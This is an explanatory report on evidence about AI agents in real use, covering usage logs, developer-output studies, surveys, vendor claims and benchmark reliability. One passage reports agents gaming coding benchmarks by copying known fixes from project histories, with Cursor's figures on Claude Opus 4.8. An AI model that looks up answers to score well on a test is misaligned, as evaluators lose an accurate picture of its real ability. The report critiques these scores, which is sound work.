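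Almost all of the scores also come from one attempt at each task. Fable 5 might complete a different set of 38 freelance projects if it tried all 240 again, and a second port of Bun might have five regressions or 200.

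## Records and surveys of agents in use

The trials described so far show how agents perform on selected tasks. Evidence about ordinary use comes from usage logs, counts of what companies and programmers produce, and surveys. Logs record what an agent and its user did but rarely whether the result was good. Output counts combine the work of people and agents. Surveys cover the most companies, but they depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit.

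### What the logs of a coding agent record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws largely on logs from Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, where it can follow a session from start to finish. Other companies run Claude in their own agents through an API. Anthropic sees the single tool calls these agents make but can't reliably tell which ones belong to the same run, so it analysed a random sample of 998,481 calls. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the underlying data. Claude judged how hard each task was, how risky each action was and whether a person was involved.

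Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works alone by timing turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the rise applies to only a tiny share of use. A turn can also be long because the model is slow.

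By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Anthropic attributes the increase to gradually growing trust, and partly to users changing a default they dislike. Selection probably contributes too, because people who found the agent untrustworthy are unlikely to have reached 750 sessions. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day.

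Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise: beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Interruption rates don't show how many problems users miss, which only experiments can measure.

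Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Asking would have helped in the kettle refund, where the agent guessed which of two orders the customer meant. But an agent could ask often and still ask about the wrong things, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

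The API sample covers more kinds of work, although software engineering accounts for nearly half of it. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement, so the true share is probably lower. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where checking every step takes more work.

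Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is one call in 125, and a long run can contain several hundred. The average combines coding agents, which mostly edit files that someone can restore, with agents that constantly write to customers. Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking calls were security evaluations.

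### Whether users hold agents back

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If this is right, many users are spending time on approvals they don't need.

Anthropic reports that the longest turns grew smoothly. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped at each release, so users' habits and product improvements probably mattered too. But these figures don't show whether the long turns ended in good work.

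Anthropic's other main argument that its models have unused ability rests on data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This evidence does include a measure of success, although Claude judged which tasks succeeded. Anthropic also released new models during those months, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Better models would explain both changes even if the old ones had no unused ability.

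Anthropic also compares its 99.9th percentile, about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. METR's figure measures how long the tasks take humans, whereas Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran. Anthropic explains this difference in a footnote and says it is not drawing conclusions across the two measures, but its main text still treats them together as a sign that users give agents too little latitude. A user who wants better than a 50% chance of success has good reason to give less, since METR's original figure for the same model at 80% success was 27 minutes.

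A proper test of the claim would randomly assign users more or less automatic approval and compare the quality of their finished work. Anthropic is measuring its own product and benefits when customers delegate more to it. The company also uses the findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. In its favour, it published the recent decline in turn length and the flaws in its classifier, neither of which helps its case.

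Figures from OpenAI suggest that more autonomy would not be enough on longer tasks. Its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, covers OpenAI's research staff, who by mid-August were running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days per human working day. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If 35% of all tasks of that length succeed, as OpenAI later estimated, and the share of successes involving intervention has not changed, at most about one in six tasks succeeds without human help.

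OpenAI relied on an automated classifier too, and excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. Researchers may also intervene because they have changed their minds, rather than because the agent made a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI could both be right, because a user may approve too many trivial edits and still have to step in when the agent chooses a bad experimental design.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

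Programmers submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records provided by the company to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company took no part in the analysis.

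The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when developers first used the tools, and the rest of the gain came as they continued using them.

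Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the basic model gives a gain of 42%. Two methods designed for people who adopt at different times give only 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate the gain because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to the tools.

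The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests in general. As He and colleagues admit, these figures don't measure the value of the extra code.

Quality is harder to judge. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, though that means the share of unmerged requests rose from 9% to 15%. The checks also changed over the same period.

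| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

A stable merge rate is weak evidence of stable quality when fewer people are checking the code. Bug-fix requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all requests, and the data can't show whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones in AI-written code. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Their measures miss outages, unreported faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

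Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable for AI. It set no limit on spending, and the monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12% and not statistically significant, which fits METR's earlier finding that AI slowed experienced programmers on mature projects. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

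### From written code to released software

After a pull request is merged, more steps remain before anyone uses the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of that process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public GitHub activity with internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to find out when each developer adopted AI tools. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

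| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Their model combines the output of one stage with human effort at the next, using a formula that economists call a CES production function. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the result is

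Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where X is the output of the earlier stage, H is human effort and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Doubling X then raises Y by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by no more than 26%, unless people also put in more effort or the tools take over some of their work. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights produce a ceiling.

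The researchers also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications had increased broadly since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra applications may be of poor quality, or people may need longer to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

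Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were privately using AI. The estimate could therefore include the effects of anything else that changed for programmers over that year. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work. To address this, the researchers matched developers on their recent activity and ran the same analysis on tools that don't use AI.

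The two studies agree more closely than they appear to, because the figures of 2.09 times and 30% measure different things. The first is for pull requests, where Demirer and colleagues found an even larger increase than He and colleagues did. The second is for releases, which He and colleagues did not measure. Demirer and colleagues do not cover software that companies build for internal use. In both studies, human review limited how much of the new code was useful. The company that He and colleagues studied got around this limit by handing much of the review to machines.

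Neither study measures how reliable the agents were. A programmer who throws away half of an agent's attempts may still produce more than before, as long as the bad attempts are quick to spot.

### How builders limit their agents

Errors are harder to spot in most work outside programming. An agent that prepares insurance claims has no compiler to check its work, and its builders may learn of an error only when an insurer delays or refuses approval. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 to find out how people build dependable agents under these conditions. They concentrated on 86 systems already in use or in a pilot, in fields from banking to healthcare.

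Of the 60 builders who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Intervening this often improves the chance of success in the model of compounding errors, where an agent with 99% success per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If a person checks the work every ten steps and catches and fixes 80% of the faulty stretches, that chance rises to 82%. If the person catches and fixes only half of them, it rises to 61%.

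Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that seeks insurance approval for medical treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but can't skip or add any. By Anthropic's definition, many of these systems would be closer to workflows than to agents.

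Other limits reduce the harm an agent's errors can do without making it more accurate. One team's agent investigates faults in live computer systems but has read-only access, so the worst it can do is give an engineer a misleading report. Some teams let an agent make changes in an isolated copy, where software checks the result before anything reaches the real system. Another team gives the agent only the access rights of the employee using it. Just over half of the surveyed systems served a company's own staff, who can recognise a strange answer more easily than a customer can. Several interviewed teams had deliberately started with staff.

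These measures reduce the two quantities in the review rule, the probability of a failure and the loss it causes. At the refund desk, a fixed sequence would force the agent to check for duplicate orders every time, making a wrong refund less likely. Read-only access would reduce the loss, but the clerk would have to make every payment. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe the general trade-off as giving up capability for control. An agent with a fixed sequence also performs poorly in cases its designers did not foresee.

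A good record under such limits is evidence about the model and its limits together, so it does not show that the same model would do well with more freedom. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a set plan, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic checks. Teams also found that replacing a model with a newer one could break instructions written around the old one's behavior, and some kept the old model running alongside the new one.

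Human evaluation was the most common way to judge whether an agent's output was correct, used by 74% of the 31 practitioners who answered that question. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe these teams as relying primarily on people, though respondents could choose several methods and 52% used a language model as a judge. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human review. Two of them sent low-confidence answers to experts and spot-checked a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks, which a team needs to calculate accuracy or pass^k. They relied on user feedback, expert opinion and comparing versions in live use.

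Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues call reliability the top challenge. In their survey, 38% of practitioners ranked "core technical performance" first, but this category also covers robustness and the ability to serve more users. Another 17% ranked compliance first, and 3% governance. The interviews are better evidence on this point because teams described in detail what went wrong and what they restricted in response.

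The sample is small and not random. The researchers recruited interviewees through their professional contacts and distributed the survey at a Berkeley conference, through an online course and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The study excluded abandoned projects by design, so it can show what surviving systems have in common but not whether those features made them survive. Even with random sampling, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, because it is based on 60 answers. The interviews and survey ended in November 2025, and builders may have loosened their limits since then. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

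### What companies tell surveys

Business surveys reach far more organisations, and each of the three below has a sponsor with an interest in the subject. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), the technology news site VentureBeat reports on its own survey. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* covers a survey commissioned by Sinch, which sells customer messaging services.

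| Survey | Who answered | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people, 595 of them at AI-using organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Large organisations scaling agents in at least one business function | 40%, up from 27% in 2025 |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 self-selected readers and panel members | Firms using autonomous agents that allow some unreviewed changes to live systems, or are building toward it within a year | 56%, down from 75% in July |
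| Sinch | More than 2,500 industry leaders | Having shut down or rolled back a customer-communications agent over a governance failure | 74% |

McKinsey's figure measures adoption, and its survey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", a definition that many of the tightly controlled systems in *Measuring Agents in Production* might not meet. Among smaller organisations, the share scaling agents stayed at 22%. The share in any particular department is also much lower than 40%, with 12% of all respondents reporting that they were scaling agents in IT and 10% in software engineering. The respondents came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and among those who use AI in their own jobs, over 70% were executives or senior managers, who may know more about their company's plans than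 about how its agents behave.

Agents can spread through a company without improving its results. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as a year before, while 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. Both questions covered AI in general, including chatbots. The 80% figure reflects respondents' opinions, and earlier trials found that people overestimate how much time AI saves them.

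Plans deserve even less weight. McKinsey's respondents were about twice as likely to expect in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce as to report a year later that it had. VentureBeat's 56% also includes plans. Of the firms with autonomous agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, meaning changes that go live after automated tests alone, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working toward allowing them.

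The figure fell from 75% to 56% between two separate groups of volunteers surveyed one month apart. Plumb points out that the August group contained more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the figure also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%, so that difference does not explain the fall. Over the same month, reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. An industry is unlikely to change its tools that fast, so the two groups probably differed in ways that VentureBeat did not measure.

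In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. This figure doesn't reflect how often failures happened, so a firm with one bad release out of 50 counts the same as a firm where all 50 were bad.

Sinch's 74% has the same weakness, because it counts companies that have rolled back at least one agent. If each company had tried five agents, and each agent had a 24% chance of being rolled back independently of the others, about three quarters of the companies would have rolled back at least one, even though about three quarters of the agents would still be running. The headline that agents "aren't cutting it" would be true of some of these companies but not others. In the survey, 98% of respondents said they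 were increasing their investment in AI.

The most common reason for a rollback was concern about exposing customer data (31%), followed by invented answers or risks to the brand (22%) and the lack of a proper audit trail (16%). A company may withdraw an agent that lacks a proper audit trail even when its answers are correct.

Companies that described their safeguards as fully mature had a higher rollback rate, 81%. Sinch says this is because they monitor their agents better and notice failures sooner. Better monitoring could raise the rollback rate even if these companies had fewer failures. For example, if 95% of companies with poor monitoring have a serious failure, and 75% of those notice it and roll back an agent, 71% of companies with poor monitoring will report a rollback. If better safeguards reduce failures to 85% of companies, but 95% of those notice the failure and roll back an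 agent, 81% will report one.

Sinch has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, because it argues that communications providers should supply much of the safety software that companies now build themselves. Other explanations fit equally well. Companies with mature safeguards may have run more agents for longer, and so had more chances of a rollback, or they may have built the safeguards because an earlier agent failed. Testing these explanations would require asking each company how many agents it had run, for how long, and whether it built its safeguards before or after its first rollback.

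## Vendor claims and the evidence behind them

Much of what buyers hear about agents comes, like Sinch's survey, from companies with something to sell. These companies mostly claim that a product is an agent, that it succeeds at a certain rate, or that it does the work of a certain number of people.

A vendor can support the claim that a product is an agent by showing the buyer logs of unfamiliar cases, so the buyer can see whether the model chose each tool call or followed a fixed path. A success rate means little unless the vendor also reports the tasks, how they were judged, the number of attempts and the exact set-up. Claims about labour need the most evidence: how much work people did before and after the agent was introduced, what it costs to check and correct the agent, and what would have happened without it.

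### Real agents and renamed chatbots

The technology advisory firm Gartner (2025) uses "agent washing" to mean rebranding chatbots, assistants and scripted automation as agents when they lack substantial agentic abilities. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real. Its press release does not list the 130, define the abilities a real agent needs or explain how the analysts arrived at the number. A different definition, such as OpenAI's looser one, could change the count a great deal. Vendors do relabel old products, but the figure of 130 is an expert impression that others cannot reproduce.

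Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared how agents are marketed with what happened when people used them. They collected 102 products sold as agents to general users and sorted the advertised uses into operating other software, creating things such as slide decks, and researching or recommending. They included anything labeled an agent, even some products closer to recommendation tools, so their collection can't show what share of the market is agent washing.

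For the user tests, the researchers chose two products that do run tools in a loop, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The 31 participants were mostly frequent chatbot users, but none had used an agent. Each attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and doable.

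Participants generally completed the tasks and were impressed. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Manus averaged 91 for slides and Operator 70, while for holidays Operator averaged 89 and Manus 78. Yet 14 of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some participants assumed that they had done something wrong. Manus invented courses that did not exist. One participant who asked for slides about bats got photographs with hardly any text to present from.

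High ratings alongside this many errors suggest that customer satisfaction is weak evidence of reliability, at least while customers are new to the product. Shome and colleagues did not have anyone do the same tasks by hand or with a chatbot, so they can't say whether the agents saved effort. The products date from 2025, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT.

Vendors publish little about how they test their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer, so all 30 are agents, at least according to their documentation. Only nine reported results on capability benchmarks. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no information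 about testing by outsiders for 23.

Four products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A system card is a document in which a developer reports its tests and the known risks. Other developers relied on documents about the underlying model, which leave out the harness.

Business platforms had the largest gaps, with no information in 66% of the safety categories, compared with 44% for chat products. They tend to offer data security certificates instead. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gives no method or results. A shop could not learn from a security certificate how often an agent refunds the wrong order. Testing is hard for these platforms because their customers write the instructions and choose the permissions, and HubSpot can't test every agent its customers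 build.

A company may have done testing even if its entry is missing that information. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The selection also favours popular products and developers worth at least $1 billion, so it largely leaves out small vendors, which may do more relabelling.

### How an honest score can mislead

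Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of 100 tasks. On a single pass through the test, it will usually score between 50% and 70%. If the vendor runs the test ten times and publishes the best result, the published score will average between 67% and 68%, though the agent is no better. A pass@10 score, which counts a task as completed if any of ten attempts succeeds, would be close to 100%.

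This can happen without any intent to deceive. Engineers try many prompts and settings during development, and the version that scores highest does so partly because it is better and partly because it was lucky. A vendor can remove the effect of that luck by choosing a version first and then testing it on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Defective tests also distort scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding problems described earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the instructions never mention, so a correct solution that uses any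 other name fails. In another, the instructions describe one bug, but the tests check for fixes to three.

Faults like these make agents look worse than they are. They affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. However, the engineers looked only at problems that the model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but not tests that are too lenient, because those produce passes. METR's maintainers found many unacceptable changes among those that passed.

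Agents look better than they are when the underlying model has seen the test problems or their answers during training, which is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's engineers had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the instructions did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that this setting had appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. GPT-5 had the answers during the questioning, but a separate model checked that it had not given too much away. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

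OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. The estimate was 34% from human reviewers and 27% from a review led by AI agents.

A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have lenient tests, which an incomplete fix can pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That range is compatible with OpenAI's figure, which also counts tasks that are too easy.

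An agent can also look up an answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports a study by Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Cursor found that in 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. When Cursor sealed off the histories and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

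Copying inflated the score by 14 percentage points, which is serious but far less than the 63% suggests. If the model had been unable to solve any of the problems whose answers it had looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%, but it apparently solved roughly three quarters of them when it could no longer look up the answers. Looking up a known fix isn't always a fault, since it might help a customer with a common bug, but most companies' bugs have no published answer.

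### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out the rules of simple puzzle games by playing them. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores came from running the same model in different harnesses.

The foundation's Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed. One preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

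| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best of six scores. This hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, because the lowest score is 96.7%, but a customer who chose low effort to save time with the Standard harness would score 17.5%. The harness made more difference than the effort level. With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score on the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

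TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a misleading comparison spread. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra a different one. TNW admits that it also printed the comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

OpenAI has a reasonable case that a generic harness understates its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published before Astra's release, reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction. In the official harness, Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, and the oldest moves disappeared once the history grew long, so it had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI uses both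 settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so a company that buys Codex will get the better memory. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different makers, and ARC Prize now reports scores from both setups.

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need, so neither score is a success rate, and 62.7% does not mean that Astra failed 37% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, even though people can solve all of them. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most work, and does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

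### Klarna and the work of 700 people

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. According to Klarna (2024), the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. OpenAI, which supplied the model, repeated Klarna's figures on its own site and listed refunds and returns among the assistant's tasks.

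Klarna's figure of 700 agents depends on how it converted chats into working time. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, which is just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. That is much less than the 11 minutes customers used to need, although a person may handle several chats at once. The assistant's two-minute average could also be shorter than the earlier 11 minutes even if it is no faster on any given question, because it may take the easy questions and hand off the hard ones.

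Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he described it as a filter in front of human support. One person's test can't show how the assistant handled millions of chats. But if Klarna's two-thirds figure included chats that the assistant handed to a person, it resolved fewer chats than the announcement implied.

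The company's later figures allow a partial check.

| Source of the figure | Equivalent full-time agents | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, February 2024 | 700 | $40 million more profit expected in 2024 |
| Filing for a stock-market listing | More than 800 | $39 million of costs saved in 2024 |
| Earnings call, November 2025 | 853 | $60 million saved |

The Information reported the middle row and called the savings pitifully small for a company that talked so much about AI. The savings nearly match the forecast, though the forecast was for profit and the savings are in costs. The figures for equivalent agents are less consistent. Customer Experience Dive, which reported on the earnings call, put the number at 700 at the beginning of 2025, whereas the filing gave more than 800 for the year before. The savings come to between $49,000 and $70,000 per equivalent agent, but the $60 million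 may cover more than one year.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which resulted in "lower quality". He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. Many headlines treated this as a retreat from AI, but the new hiring at that point consisted of two freelance agents and a trial of flexible shifts. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "still AI-first" and still not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, interpreted the change as a refinement. But Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought Klarna had "overpivoted".

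Klarna's claim was about the work its AI did, not about dismissing staff. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company did not employ customer-service agents itself. The effect would therefore have fallen largely on outside contractors. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that the 2024 announcement sent shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance sharply down.

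Klarna's business results are better evidence of a gain than its count of equivalent agents. Computer Weekly reports that Klarna's third-quarter revenue rose from $433 million in 2022 to $903 million in 2025, while its workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000, so revenue per employee almost quadrupled. Klarna says AI took on the work of people who left. But it had also outsourced more of its operations during leaner times, which reduces headcount without removing the work, and a payments company can grow without adding staff in proportion. These totals can't show how much of the improvement came from customer service, or from AI at all.

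In November 2026 Klarna announced another assistant, which finds a product, buys it and handles returns. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) invites customers to join a waiting list. The assistant will handle customers' money, so its errors will be more serious than a wrong answer in a chat. So far the evidence for it is the company's announcement.

### Salesforce and two cases of alleged fraud

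Salesforce, which sells business software, offers agents under the name Agentforce and uses them for its own customer support. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. The company then explained that its agents had lowered the number of support cases, that it no longer filled every vacancy, and that it had moved hundreds of employees to other jobs. The drop of about 4,000 support jobs therefore overstates how many people were dismissed because of AI.

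Three months later, Salesforce executives acknowledged that they had become less confident in language models, and the company was adding fixed rules to Agentforce to make it predictable. The builders surveyed in *Measuring Agents in Production* did something similar, and it may well make the product more reliable. It also moves the product toward what Anthropic would call a workflow, although Salesforce had set a goal of one billion agents. Neither the staffing figures nor the design change shows how often Agentforce resolves a case correctly.

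Klarna and Salesforce revised their accounts in public. In two other cases, US authorities have alleged that the vendor's claims were deceptive. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could hold telephone conversations in place of human sales and service staff. The FTC alleged that Air AI had misled small businesses about how much they would earn and whether they could get their money back, and that some had lost as much as $250,000. The complaint is mainly about earnings and refunds, so it offers little evidence on how well such software works.

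In the other case, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. He had raised more than $40 million from investors by claiming that AI completed purchases on shopping websites. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. A complaint and an indictment contain allegations, not court findings.

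If the allegations about Nate are true, a demonstration would not have exposed the problem, because the customer received the goods either way. Investors would have needed records of individual purchases showing what share went through without a person. The same applies to a modern agent whose vendor employs people to handle difficult cases. That arrangement is fine if the vendor discloses it, but the buyer needs to know who is doing the work and whether the price will hold as volume grows.

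### The origins of popular failure figures

Sceptics' numbers often have no better basis than the vendors' own. In the same press release as the estimate of 130 real vendors, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Nobody can check this forecast until then, and even then they would need a list of the projects that had existed. Gartner expected rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls to cause the cancellations, so a cancellation would not necessarily mean that the agent made too many mistakes.

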